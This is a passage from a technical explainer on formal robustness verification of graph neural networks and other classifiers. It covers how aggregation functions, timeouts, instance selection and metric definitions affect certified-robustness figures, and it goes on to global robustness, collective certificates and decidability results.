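Mean had the most robust instances on Cornell, MUTAG and ENZYMES, and max had the most on the other four datasets. Timeouts can't explain mean's lead on MUTAG and ENZYMES. On ENZYMES, RobLight left 44 instances unsolved with sum and 14 with max, but even if all of these were robust, sum and max would still be well behind mean.

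The disagreement is clearest where the two teams used the same dataset and budget. Liu and colleagues don't list their robust counts by function, but the counts for two deletions can be calculated from a comparison of two versions of GNNev. The table gives the percentage of papers proved robust.

| Dataset and team | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Liu and colleagues | 72% | 72% | 44% |
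| Cora, Lu and colleagues | 66% | 68% | 67% |
| CiteSeer, Liu and colleagues | 82% | 77% | 46% |
| CiteSeer, Lu and colleagues | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Mean is far behind sum and max in Liu and colleagues' networks, while the choice of function makes almost no difference in Lu and colleagues' networks. The verifiers are unlikely to be the cause, since their results were consistent on the same networks. The most likely explanation is that the networks were different. Liu and colleagues used three layers and trained for up to 400 passes through the data, and Lu and colleagues used four layers and 1,000 passes. Each function also needs its own trained network, and neither team reports repeating the training from different random starts, so a difference between two functions may just be random variation in training.

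Liu and colleagues' Cora network with mean aggregation classified 81.39% of the test papers correctly, slightly more than the networks with sum or max, so poor training doesn't explain the weak results for mean.

The type of attack may matter too, because the attacker in Lu and colleagues' tests on MUTAG and ENZYMES could also add edges. As in the three-neighbour example, a new neighbour with an extreme value can completely determine a maximum but has less influence on a mean. That would fit the MUTAG results, where RobLight proved 224 instances robust with mean and only 3 with max. It doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' Amazon results, though, where mean was the most vulnerable to added edges too.

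The tests of attribute changes cover only mean, so they can't settle how it compares with sum and max. With mean, changing a single attribute could, in the worst case, alter the prediction for 75.8% of the accounts or reviews tested, but nobody has published the corresponding figures for sum or max.

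## What do results for "robust instances" and "all instances" tell us?

Many of the tables behind these comparisons have separate columns for "all instances" and "robust instances". These labels only show which test cases are counted. Researchers run the verifier on every instance, then recalculate the results for only those with a "robust" verdict, using the same property and attacker.

### Why researchers separate the robust instances

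Hojny and colleagues explain that simpler search methods can often find an attack on a non-robust instance. An exact solver's speed matters most on robust instances, where the solver has to rule out every attack.

In the MUTAG times given earlier, tighter bounds slowed Gurobi down over all 1,589 instances but sped it up on the 44 that were robust. Someone who needs proofs of robustness and relied on the overall average would therefore choose the version that is slower for their purpose. The ENZYMES results fit the paper's reasoning less well. With the tighter bounds, SCIP averaged 83 seconds on the robust instances and, by subtraction, about 452 seconds on the rest.

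Hojny and colleagues had no independent record of which instances were robust, so they ran five versions of their method and counted an instance as robust if every version that finished found it robust. One "robust" verdict and four timeouts are enough. An instance that none of the five solved presumably doesn't count, even if it is robust. On ENZYMES, their best version solved 3,548 of the 3,549 instances counted as robust, but the hardest robust instances may be missing from that total, so the result doesn't show that this version can prove robustness for nearly every robust instance.

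Lu and colleagues use the same two headings, but each tool's "robust" column covers the instances that tool proved robust. On Cora with max aggregation, that is 7,096 instances for RobLight and 4,394 for GNNev, so the times in those two columns are averaged over different sets of instances.

Neither kind of "robust" group can be used to measure how robust a network is. Each group contains only instances that a verifier proved robust, so 100% of its instances are robust, whether they make up 3% of the original instances, as on MUTAG, or all of them.

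### One network, three percentages

A certified share is the number of robust instances divided by a stated total, so it depends on which total is used. On Cora with max aggregation, GNNev solved 7,092 of 10,832 instances and proved 4,394 robust, which is 62% of the solved instances but 41% of all instances. RobLight proved 7,096 of the same 10,832 instances robust, or 66%. Only the verifier changed between these results; the network, papers and attacker were the same.

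The table gives these percentages for all five node datasets with max aggregation.

| Dataset | GNNev, of solved | GNNev, of all | RobLight, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62% | 41% | 66% |
| CiteSeer | 77% | 64% | 78% |
| Cornell | 48% | 36% | 53% |
| Texas | 79% | 60% | 75% |
| Wisconsin | 76% | 47% | 72% |

If the proofs are correct, the share of all instances proven robust can be too low but not too high, because it counts every unsolved instance as not robust. The share of solved instances proven robust can be wrong in either direction. GNNev's was too low on Cora and Cornell and too high on Texas and Wisconsin. The direction depends on whether the unsolved instances are robust more or less often than the solved ones, which can't be determined from GNNev's results alone.

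When a verifier leaves instances unsolved, it is safer to report the share of robust instances as a range. GNNev left 3,740 Cora instances unsolved, so from its results we know only that between 41% and 75% of all instances are robust. RobLight left 19 unsolved, which narrows the range to between 65.5% and 65.7%.

Timeouts can also reverse a comparison between two networks. GNNev proved 4,741 Cora instances robust with sum and 4,394 with max, which makes the sum network look more robust. RobLight proved 6,824 with sum and 7,096 with max, which makes the max network look more robust. The order differs because GNNev solved about a thousand fewer instances with max.

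RobLight's 66% counts each Cora paper once per budget, so even this figure isn't the percentage of papers that are robust. With max aggregation, about 80% of the papers in the robustness-radius experiment described earlier withstood one deletion, and between 56% and 57% withstood ten. A different set of budgets would have given a different percentage for the same network.

### Average times leave out the hardest problems

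Lu and colleagues point out that their average times cover only completed instances. A tool that times out on hard instances therefore gets a lower average time than it would if it eventually solved them.

In their test of weak robustness on Cora, GNNev averaged 27 seconds and the tool of Hojny and colleagues averaged 54, so GNNev looks twice as fast. But GNNev solved only 7,509 instances, compared with 8,912 for the other tool. If each unsolved instance counts as the full 300 seconds allowed, the averages become 111 seconds for GNNev and 97 for the other tool. The order also reverses on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. These adjusted averages are still too low, since an unsolved instance would have taken longer than 300 seconds. (The older tool's count also includes some verdicts that RobLight contradicts.)

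The same problem affects Lu and colleagues' conclusion that robust instances are easier than non-robust ones for solvers such as Gurobi. On Cora with sum aggregation, GNNev averaged 18 seconds on the robust instances it solved and about 31 on the non-robust ones, but it also timed out more often on the robust ones. Counting each timeout as 300 seconds raises the averages to 104 seconds for robust instances and 72 for non-robust ones, so the robust instances look harder. With max aggregation, robust instances still look easier after the same adjustment, averaging 149 seconds compared with 195 for non-robust ones.

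An average over solved instances can stay flat while a problem gets much harder. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) tested α,β-CROWN on small networks that raise values to a power instead of applying ReLU, with five instances at each power.

| Power | Timeouts, of 5 | Average time, solved only | Average time, with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
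| 16 | 0 | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |
| 18 | 1 | 8.5 s | 68.4 s |
| 20 | 2 | 9.5 s | 129.1 s |
| 22 | 3 | 8.9 s | 187.5 s |

The annual verification competition does not use average times in its scoring. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct verdict within the time limit earned 10 points in 2026, however long it took, while a timeout earned none and a wrong verdict lost 150. Another way to avoid averages is to plot how many instances a tool has solved after each amount of time, as Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do.

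### Which inputs the researchers tested

The results also depend on which inputs the researchers chose to verify. Lu and colleagues' totals for the node datasets include the 30% of nodes they used to train the networks, as well as nodes with no incoming edges. Nodes with no incoming edges are automatically robust to an attacker who can only delete edges, because there is nothing to delete. They are probably common in CiteSeer, where nodes have 1.4 incoming edges on average.

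Liu and colleagues tested every paper in Cora and CiteSeer, but chose 1,000 nodes at random from each of the larger Amazon and Yelp datasets. A random sample of that size estimates the share for the whole dataset to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time.

Competition benchmarks are instead meant to show differences between verifiers, so they often leave out inputs that would be too easy. The table gives the selection rules for four image benchmarks in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues.

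| Benchmark | Selection rule |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 random test images per network, leaving out those that a quick method can already prove robust |
| ViT | 100 random images per network, leaving out those that a quick method can prove robust and those with a known attack |
| MetaRoom | Images that the network classifies correctly before the camera moves |
| Challenging Certified Training | Ten images per network, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN took on them |

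The share of images certified on these benchmarks is therefore not an estimate of the share for the dataset they came from. The last benchmark shows how large the difference can be. Its author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the runs timed out. He then drew 30% of the benchmark's images from those timeouts. A verifier that performed like α,β-CROWN would leave that 30% unsolved, although it could solve 95% of the original images.

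### Certified accuracy also requires the right label

A certified share counts a stable wrong prediction as a success. Certified accuracy, the measure that Brau and colleagues use, also requires the right label, so it can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

The full runs behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark give both ordinary and certified accuracy. The fractions in the table are the largest permitted change to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The last column divides certified accuracy by ordinary accuracy.

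| Images and network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified, of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 62% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 67% |

If researchers tested only correctly classified images, they would report 67% for the TinyImageNet network instead of 28%. Both figures are correct, but users need the lower one if they can't tell in advance which images the network will get right.

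Timeouts also affect comparisons of certified accuracy. In the first two rows, the standard-width network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. If all the images that timed out were correctly classified and robust, certified accuracy would rise to 72.6% for the standard-width network and 74.6% for the wide one.

Some papers report accuracy and certified share separately, which gives only a range for certified accuracy. If a network classifies 80% of its inputs correctly and a verifier proves 70% of the same inputs robust, between 50% and 70% of the inputs are both correctly classified and proved robust. The figure is 50% if the verifier proves every misclassified input robust.

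A metric called "accuracy" may not compare predictions with the correct labels. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs that a verifier certifies. It calls the reference class the "true class", but its formula uses the class with the highest score. Taken literally, this definition gives a certified share, which can include inputs that the network misclassifies.

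### Robust inputs that a verifier misses

Maleki and Adibi focus mainly on incomplete verifiers. The share of inputs that such a verifier certifies is only a lower bound on the share that are robust. Attacks provide an upper bound, because an input with a successful attack can't be robust.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, a slow verifier with tight bounds certified 22% of the inputs by itself. Running a faster, looser verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining inputs, raised the certified share to 36% and cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs were robust, so adding the faster verifier narrowed the possible range for the same network's robust share from 22–48% to 36–48%.

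In theory, the tighter verifier should have certified everything that the looser one could, but Maleki and Adibi explain that in practice it often failed to reach a solution. The looser verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and 14% and 22% add up to 36%, which suggests that no input was certified by both.

They describe an input without a certificate as "verified as non-robust". This is misleading, because failing to prove that an input is robust doesn't show that it isn't. With the combined method, 64% of the inputs had no certificate, but the attacks succeeded on only 52%. The other 12% may or may not be robust.

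### Benchmarks with known answers

All of these counts depend on what the verifiers report. Troxell and colleagues instead build networks so that the answer is determined in advance. Their benchmark, VeriStress-GT, has 225 instances, all designed to be robust.

One construction uses pairs of values that can't both be negative. Suppose the permitted changes to an input let some quantity t vary between −3 and 3, and the network computes 1 + t and 1 − t. These add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. The network applies ReLU to both, takes the larger result in each pair, and uses the smallest of these as the score of the predicted class. Every other class scores 0, so the margin is always at least 1. But a verifier that bounds the two values separately finds that each can be as low as −2. It then has to allow for both ReLUs giving 0, which would make the margin 0.

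Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers ten minutes per instance.

| Verifier | Proved, of all 225 | Proved, of 14 with paired values |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 (86%) | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 (84%) | 6 |
| PyRAT | 160 (71%) | 14 |
| Marabou | 122 (54%) | 2 |
| nnenum | 105 (47%) | 0 |

Because the true robust share is 100%, these percentages measure the verifiers' performance rather than the networks' robustness. They also depend on the mix of instances. All five verifiers solved the 50 instances from one construction, which make up almost half of nnenum's total. Some of the scores are low because Marabou and nnenum don't support several of the network types.

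Several verifiers also gave wrong answers. For one construction, Troxell and colleagues calculated the exact distance to the nearest attack and set the permitted change to 99.9% of it, so no attack was possible. Some verifiers still reported one, mostly because of numerical tolerances.

A benchmark made up only of robust instances can't expose the more dangerous error, a false proof of robustness. A program that always output "robust" would score 100% on VeriStress-GT. Troxell and colleagues found such an error when they separately tested non-robust instances, where the permitted change was larger than the exact distance. One popular verifier mishandled properties with several alternatives joined by "or", which is how competition files express robustness against all rival classes, and falsely certified some of these instances as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

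The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark includes both kinds of answer. It turns 100 logical formulas into networks, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Half of the formulas have a solution, which corresponds to a counterexample, and half have none.

The known answers in VeriStress-GT aren't all equally certain. For the 22 instances with powers instead of ReLU, Troxell and colleagues searched from 50 random starting points for a point where the prediction changes. They kept an instance if they found none, which is strong evidence of robustness but not a proof. The answers for the 31 instances based on an exact distance depend on a mixed-integer solver, which has numerical tolerances.

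VeriStress-GT doesn't yet include graph neural networks, which Troxell and colleagues list as future work.

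## Can stability be proved for every possible input?

All the verdicts so far apply only to the specific inputs that were checked. RobLight's results on Cora cover the 2,708 papers in one citation graph, so they prove nothing about a paper added later. Global robustness would cover every possible input, but in its plain form, only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can satisfy it. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker properties that a useful classifier can satisfy.

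Proving robustness around more individual images doesn't come close to a global proof. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbor in the test set. Even the closest pair differs by 0.33 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each proof allows changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the regions that the proofs cover don't touch. Together, all 10,000 regions fill less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the space of possible images. Most of the remaining space is noise that nobody would submit, but it also contains nearly every digit that people will write in the future.

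The choice of test inputs can also change the result. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two test sets that lie close together and represent the same data equally well. The same classifier is robust on 70% of one and 40% of the other.

### Why the plain property fails

The plain global property is the local one with "for every x" in front:

for every x and every x′ in Q(x), f(x′) = f(x).

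If an image classifier were stable at every possible input, no permitted change to any image could alter its class. A picture of a 3 can be turned into a picture of an 8 in steps small enough that each is a permitted change, so the 3 and the 8 would get the same class, as would every other image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the same point in terms of decision boundaries. Unless a classifier is degenerate, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, and stability would require inputs on either side of it to get the same class.

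The argument also works for graphs, even though edges can't change gradually. Suppose the nodes and their attributes are fixed, and no single edge flip changes the class of node v in any graph on these nodes. We can turn any of these graphs into any other by flipping the edges on which they differ, one at a time. The assumption applies to every graph along the way, so v keeps its class throughout. With four nodes, there are 12 possible directed edges and 4,096 graphs, each at most 12 flips from any other, so v must have the same class in all of them.

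Such a classifier can still use the attributes, but the edges cannot affect the class it predicts. This holds even if an attacker can only delete edges, because deleting them one by one turns any graph into the graph with no edges, so all graphs with the same attributes must share a class. The requirement is weaker if only a short list of edges is fragile. If that list is the same for every graph, only graphs that differ solely in fragile edges must share a class.

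### The weak property allows some boundaries

We now replace the general property with weak robustness against the next class number. No published paper seems to have worked out what this requires when it must hold for every input. The derivation below, like the one for graphs above, is original, but it uses only the definitions.

Suppose two graphs differ by one edge, and a node has class c in the first and class d in the second. Weak robustness at the first graph means that c still scores higher than its fixed rival in the second graph. That rival can't be d, because d has the highest score there. Likewise, weak robustness at the second graph means that the fixed rival of d can't be c. A one-edge change can therefore switch a node between two classes only if neither is the other's fixed rival.

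With two or three classes, every pair consists of a class and its rival. With three, class 2 is the rival of class 1, class 3 of class 2, and class 1 of class 3. No two classes can share a border, so the classifier must again give the same answer for all graphs with the same nodes and attributes.

Suppose there are four classes, with class 1 opposed to class 2 and class 3 opposed to class 4, so that 1 and 3 can border each other, as can 2 and 4. Class 1 always scores 2.5, class 3 scores one more than the node's number of neighbours, and classes 2 and 4 always score 0. A node with one neighbour belongs to class 1, because class 3 scores only 2. Adding a second neighbour raises class 3's score to 3 and moves the node to class 3. Yet class 1 always outscores class 2, and class 3 always outscores class 4. A classifier can therefore be proved weakly robust for every possible graph and still give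 an answer that depends on a single edge.

| Number of classes | Classes that the node can have |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Only one |
| 4 | At most two (1 and 3, or 2 and 4) |
| 5 or more | All of them |

The limit is two because classes 1 and 3 cannot border classes 2 or 4, so no series of single flips can lead from one pair to the other. With five classes, the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 never puts a class next to its fixed rival, so a classifier could go through all five as the number of neighbours grows.

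The table assumes that the attacker can both add and delete edges. If only deletions count, three classes are enough for a boundary. A deletion is then allowed to change the prediction from class 1 to class 3, because class 1's rival is class 2. The reverse change would make class 3 lose to its rival, class 1, but it requires adding an edge, which the property doesn't cover.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

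Leino and colleagues avoid the impossibility by giving the network an extra output, ⊥, for declining to answer. Their version of global robustness requires that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same class, unless the network declines at least one of them. The network can still assign different classes, as long as a strip of declined inputs separates them.

To decide when to decline, the method uses a Lipschitz constant for each score, the most that the score can change per unit of distance that the input moves (the L of Lipschitz robustness). Let j be the predicted class, yᵢ the score of class i and Kᵢ its constant. The score of ⊥ is

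y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε over all i ≠ j.

This allows for the largest gain by a rival and the largest loss by the predicted class, as in the earlier argument about how far scores can move. The network answers if yⱼ is still higher and declines otherwise.

The databases paper from the first example scored 4.1 for its own class and 2.6 for theory, the closest rival. Suppose only its attributes can change, and all three constants are 2. For ε = 0.3, theory gives the highest value, 2.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.8, which is below 4.1, so the network outputs "databases". For ε = 0.4, the value is 4.2, which is above 4.1, so the network declines.

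An answer under this rule guarantees that the original network is locally robust within ε of the input. Applying the rule with ε/2 is enough to keep inputs with different answers more than ε apart. If two inputs within ε of each other had different answers, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both, and the original network would have to assign it both classes, which is impossible.

Certifying a new input with this rule takes little more computation than running the network on it, because Leino and colleagues bound each constant only once for the whole network. The bound is the product of the largest factors by which the successive layers can stretch a change. Earlier researchers had found such bounds far too large on normally trained networks. Leino and colleagues therefore include ⊥ in training and always count it as a wrong answer, which pushes the network towards smaller constants.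 On MNIST, their network classified 63% of the test images correctly and with a certificate, for changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance.

They also prove that whenever a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier gives those inputs the same classes and certifies them all with a single constant for the whole input space. Training may not find that classifier, though, and the computed bound may be looser than the true constant.

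A network that always declines to answer also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee is informative only when reported with the share of inputs that get an answer. The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from turning an answer into a refusal. The databases paper gets an answer at ε = 0.3 because its margin of 1.5 is above the required 1.2, but a small change to its attributes could reduce the margin to 1.1, and the network would then decline to answer.

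### One rival at a time, and only when confident

A tighter version of the rule bounds how fast each margin changes instead of each score. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes the test as

margin over k > L(k)·ε, for every rival k,

where L(k) is the Lipschitz constant of that margin. It can be smaller than the sum of the two scores' constants, because scores that rise together leave the margin unchanged. Passing the test for one fixed rival proves weak robustness within ε, and passing it for all rivals proves general robustness. Since L(k) is known in advance, each extra rival costs one comparison, so there is no reason to stop at one.

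The same inequality gives another workable global property, stability above a confidence level. Whenever the predicted class leads every rival by more than some threshold, no change within ε may alter the prediction. Inputs near a boundary have small margins, so they are exempt. If no margin has a constant above L, a threshold of L·ε is always high enough. With L = 4 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 1.2 and the databases paper qualifies. If the best available bound is L = 40, the threshold rises to 12 and the paper no longer qualifies, even if the network is the same.

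An exact search over the whole input space could find the lowest valid threshold, but this is much harder than checking one input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that verifiers for global robustness can't yet handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

Murray shows that rounding errors can invalidate Lipschitz certificates, even though these certificates overestimate how much a network's output can change. He tested a certifier whose code came with a formal proof of correctness, using the same three image networks as its developers. For each network, he found inputs that the certifier declared robust although another input within the certified distance got a different class. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, but the networks used rounded numbers.

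The search found failures with standard 32-bit numbers at distances far too small to matter for the images, but with 16-bit formats it more easily found failures at distances that could matter. Murray then derived a stricter test that allows for rounding and overflow, and checked the proof by computer. This test still certifies enough inputs to be practical on the networks he tried, which are ordinary layered networks with ReLU, not graph networks.

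### Mapping the stable region in advance

Calzavara and colleagues analyze the stability of decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its attributes with fixed thresholds. Their data-independent analysis uses only the classifier, without a test set, to identify regions of the input space where no permitted change to an input can alter its classification.

For example, suppose a tree has one rule that assigns an input to the left class if an attribute is at most 10 and to the right class otherwise. If an attacker can shift the attribute by up to 0.75, inputs up to 9.25 and above 10.75 are stable, but an attack can succeed on any other input. For a set of trees that vote, the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so the analysis proves stability for only part of the stable region.

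This map turns any classifier into one that satisfies Leino and colleagues' definition, without retraining. The new classifier returns the original class for inputs inside the proved region and abstains on all others. If a permitted change turns one classified input into another, both have the same class because the first is stable.

The map can also be used to check resilience, which Calzavara and colleagues define as a property between local and global robustness. A classifier is resilient at a test input if it classifies the input correctly and is stable there and at every input in a chosen neighbourhood. In the one-rule tree, an input of 9 is stable, since an attacker can raise it only to 9.75. But a neighbourhood extending 0.5 in each direction includes 9.5, which an attacker can raise to 10.25, so the tree is not resilient at 9. In the illustration with two test sets, resilience is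 40% on both, which removes the apparent advantage of the luckier set.

Resilience protects against small chance variations in sampling, but it still starts from a list of test inputs, so it doesn't cover new inputs unlike all of them.

### Verifying groups of inputs

Another line of work still proves local robustness, but for many inputs together. BaVerLy, the verifier of Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, forms small batches of images that activate a network in similar ways. It analyses each image separately in the early layers, then merges the batch into a single problem for the remaining layers. If the merged problem has no counterexample, every image in the batch is robust. Otherwise, BaVerLy removes the suspect image, checks it separately and continues with the others.

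On average this was 2.3 times as fast as checking the images one by one, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. The result is still a separate local proof for each listed image, and the paper states explicitly that it gives no guarantee around unseen images.

A collective certificate counts how many predictions must survive the same attack. In node classification, the network classifies every node from one shared graph, so an attacker who wants to change many predictions has to do it with a single altered graph. Single-node proofs don't account for this because each one is based on the worst graph for its own node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for computing collective certificates.

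Suppose ten nodes lie in separate parts of a graph, and each changes class if the attacker deletes one particular edge nearby. The attacker may delete three edges in total. None of the ten has a single-node proof, since the attacker could choose any of them as the target. But three deletions can change at most three predictions, so at least seven stay the same. Write Sₙ(G′) = 1 if node n keeps its class in the altered graph G′, and 0 otherwise. Then

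sum over n of the minimum of Sₙ(G′) ≤ minimum over G′ of the sum of all Sₙ(G′).

On the left, the attacker picks a new graph for each node, while on the right, the attacker must use the same graph for all nodes. The example gives 0 on the left and 7 on the right.

Schuchardt and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the right-hand side. They first use existing single-node certificates to find, for each node n, the smallest number of changes pₙ at which its proof fails. An optimiser then distributes the attacker's budget over the graph. It counts node n's prediction as lost only if at least pₙ changes fall within the part of the graph that can affect that node. For speed, they allow fractions of a change, which keeps the lower bound valid.

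On CiteSeer, the weighted average number of attribute deletions that the certificates could tolerate rose from 7.18 to 351.73. With the single-node certificates of Zügner and Günnemann, the same average for attribute additions rose from 17.12 to 971.36. Both averages give more weight to budgets at which more predictions keep their guarantee. They don't mean that any particular node can withstand 351 deletions, because a collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive but not which ones. In the example above, each of the ten nodes remains vulnerable.

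The same reasoning applies to the Cora results of Lu and colleagues. By deleting one edge, an attacker could change the prediction for any one of 582 papers. The other 2,126 have single-paper proofs, so at least that many predictions stay the same after any one deletion. The number may be far higher, because a deletion affects only papers within a few steps of the missing edge.

Edge additions weaken the method because, in a two-layer network, an attacker who can add edges could bring any node within reach of any other. Changes anywhere in the graph might then affect every prediction, so the method no longer benefits from the distance between nodes. A collective certificate also starts from one given graph, so it covers all of that graph's nodes but not other graphs.

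### Which questions about all graphs have an algorithm?

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise. For one graph and a finite list of edge changes, a verifier can always find the answer eventually, even though the problem is coNP-complete. A question that covers graphs of any size may be undecidable.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove that verifying networks that classify whole graphs using sum aggregation and ReLU is undecidable if the graphs can be arbitrarily large and have sufficiently varied attributes. The proof uses a puzzle in which each tile has one word on top and another below. A solution is a row of tiles, with repeats allowed, whose top and bottom spell the same text. For example, the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, laid in the order 1,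 3, 1, 2, spell aabbaaabb on both lines. No algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. For each set, Sälzer and Lange build a network that outputs 0 exactly when its input graph describes a solution. A verifier that could always determine whether some graph gives 0 would therefore determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is impossible.

They also prove that verification is possible for networks that classify nodes, provided that no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. In a network with K layers, the output for a node depends only on nodes within K steps of it, and unrolling this neighbourhood gives a tree. The tree's size is bounded, so it can have only finitely many shapes. For example, with at most three neighbours per node and four layers, it has at most 46 nodes. For each shape, the graph network becomes an ordinary neural network,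 which existing methods can verify exactly.

Sälzer has since determined how hard this bounded problem is. Deciding whether a network accepts any graph of bounded degree is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This holds even for a limit of three neighbours per node. (The idea for the proof came from an AI model, GPT-6 Astra.)

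If a node can have any number of neighbours, the answer depends on the activation function, which each layer applies to its result. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) studied satisfiability, which asks whether a network accepts any node in any graph. If acceptance represents an unwanted output, a "no" proves that the output never occurs. Their networks use sum aggregation on graphs whose nodes have yes-or-no attributes. They compared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, with truncated ReLU, which also replaces numbers above 1 with 1.

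| What a layer adds up | Truncated ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours along one edge direction | Decidable | Decidable |
| Neighbours along both directions | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Neighbours along both directions and all nodes in the graph | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Truncation helps because it leaves only finitely many possible values. Suppose a layer counts the neighbours with some attribute and multiplies the count by 1/4. With truncated ReLU, the result is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, however many neighbours there are, whereas with ReLU it can be any multiple of 0.25. If the weights are fractions, truncation leaves finitely many possible values after every layer, and Benedikt and colleagues can translate the whole network into a formula about numbers of neighbours, a kind of formula for which an algorithm was already known.

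The networks of Liu and colleagues use ReLU and collect values only along incoming edges, so for sum aggregation and yes-or-no attributes they belong in the first row. On an undirected graph, each edge carries values both ways, so the same kind of network belongs in the second row and the problem is undecidable.

Many networks sum over all the nodes only in a final layer. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that satisfiability is decidable for networks with truncated ReLU if each layer sums over either neighbours or the whole graph, but not both. The undecidable case in the table needs a layer that sums over both.

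Max aggregation is easier to analyse over all graphs. The maximum of any number of neighbours' values is one of those values, so a network with yes-or-no attributes can produce only finitely many values even with ordinary ReLU. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) shows that max networks express exactly the properties of modal logic, whose formulas can require that some or every neighbour has a given property. Satisfiability is decidable in modal logic, so it is also decidable for max networks with fractional weights.

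With mean aggregation, truncation no longer leaves a finite set of values, because the share of neighbours with an attribute can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Schönherr and Lutz find that mean networks exactly match a logic of proportions, but only when the size of the graph is fixed. Over graphs of all sizes, mean networks can express properties outside the logics they consider, so the approach through modal logic doesn't settle decidability for mean networks.

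Limited-precision numbers make the set of values finite again, so the method from *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, mentioned earlier, also decides satisfiability for mean aggregation. Adding a sum over the whole graph keeps the problem decidable but makes it much harder. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that if the number of nodes is capped, the difficulty drops to NP-complete for finding a graph with a given property and coNP-complete for proving that none exists.

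Satisfiability concerns one graph at a time, while stability compares a graph with its altered versions. For attribute changes, stability can be expressed as a satisfiability problem by giving every node two sets of attributes, one original and one altered, and running two copies of the network, one on each set. The question is then whether the copies ever disagree at a node. The 2024 results make this decidable for networks that use truncated ReLU and sum over neighbours.

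As argued earlier, any network that uses the attributes will fail if the attacker can alter all of them. The question is more useful when asked about a single attribute that should never matter, such as a marker for the software that created a record. A proof that the copies never disagree would show that this marker does not affect the prediction for any node in any graph.

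## What can a safety claim say on the strength of each proof?

Engineers who have to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use often write a safety case, a structured argument that backs each claim with evidence. A robustness proof can serve as evidence, but only for the claim it proves. Take Lu and colleagues' result for Cora with one deletion allowed, where RobLight had no timeouts. Its proofs of weak robustness support this claim:

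*For 2,514 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, deleting any one citation does not let the next class in the numbering overtake the class that this network predicts.*

Its proofs of general robustness support a different one:

*For 2,126 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, deleting any one citation does not change the class that this network predicts.*

Only the general claim is about the network's answer.

### Three overstatements

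Under the weak result, 2,514 papers are robust to one deletion against one rival class. A summary needs the words "against one rival class", because for 388 of those papers one deletion can make some other class win.

The 79% is the share of papers proved robust, not a property of the model. A paper that joins the graph later has no proof, and it can invalidate existing ones. Because the network has four layers, a new citation within four steps of an old paper can change the values behind that paper's prediction. RobLight considered only deletions, so its proofs don't cover the larger graph. If a graph keeps growing, a robustness claim needs a date, and someone has to rerun the verifier. Rerunning RobLight on Cora takes little compute.

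The claim "no attack can change the prediction" leaves out the limits that the proof places on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues tested added edges on Cora, the attacker could add edges only from a "fragile" list, a random selection of 2,708 of the about 7.3 million missing edges. A real attacker would not choose at random. They acknowledge in a footnote that GNNev is exact only for the list it receives.

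Some attacks don't fit into such a list. An attacker may create new nodes, or tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong weights. A robustness proof assumes the weights are fixed, so poisoned training data needs a separate kind of certificate. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes its guarantees as the first effective ones for node classification against both altered training labels and altered edges.

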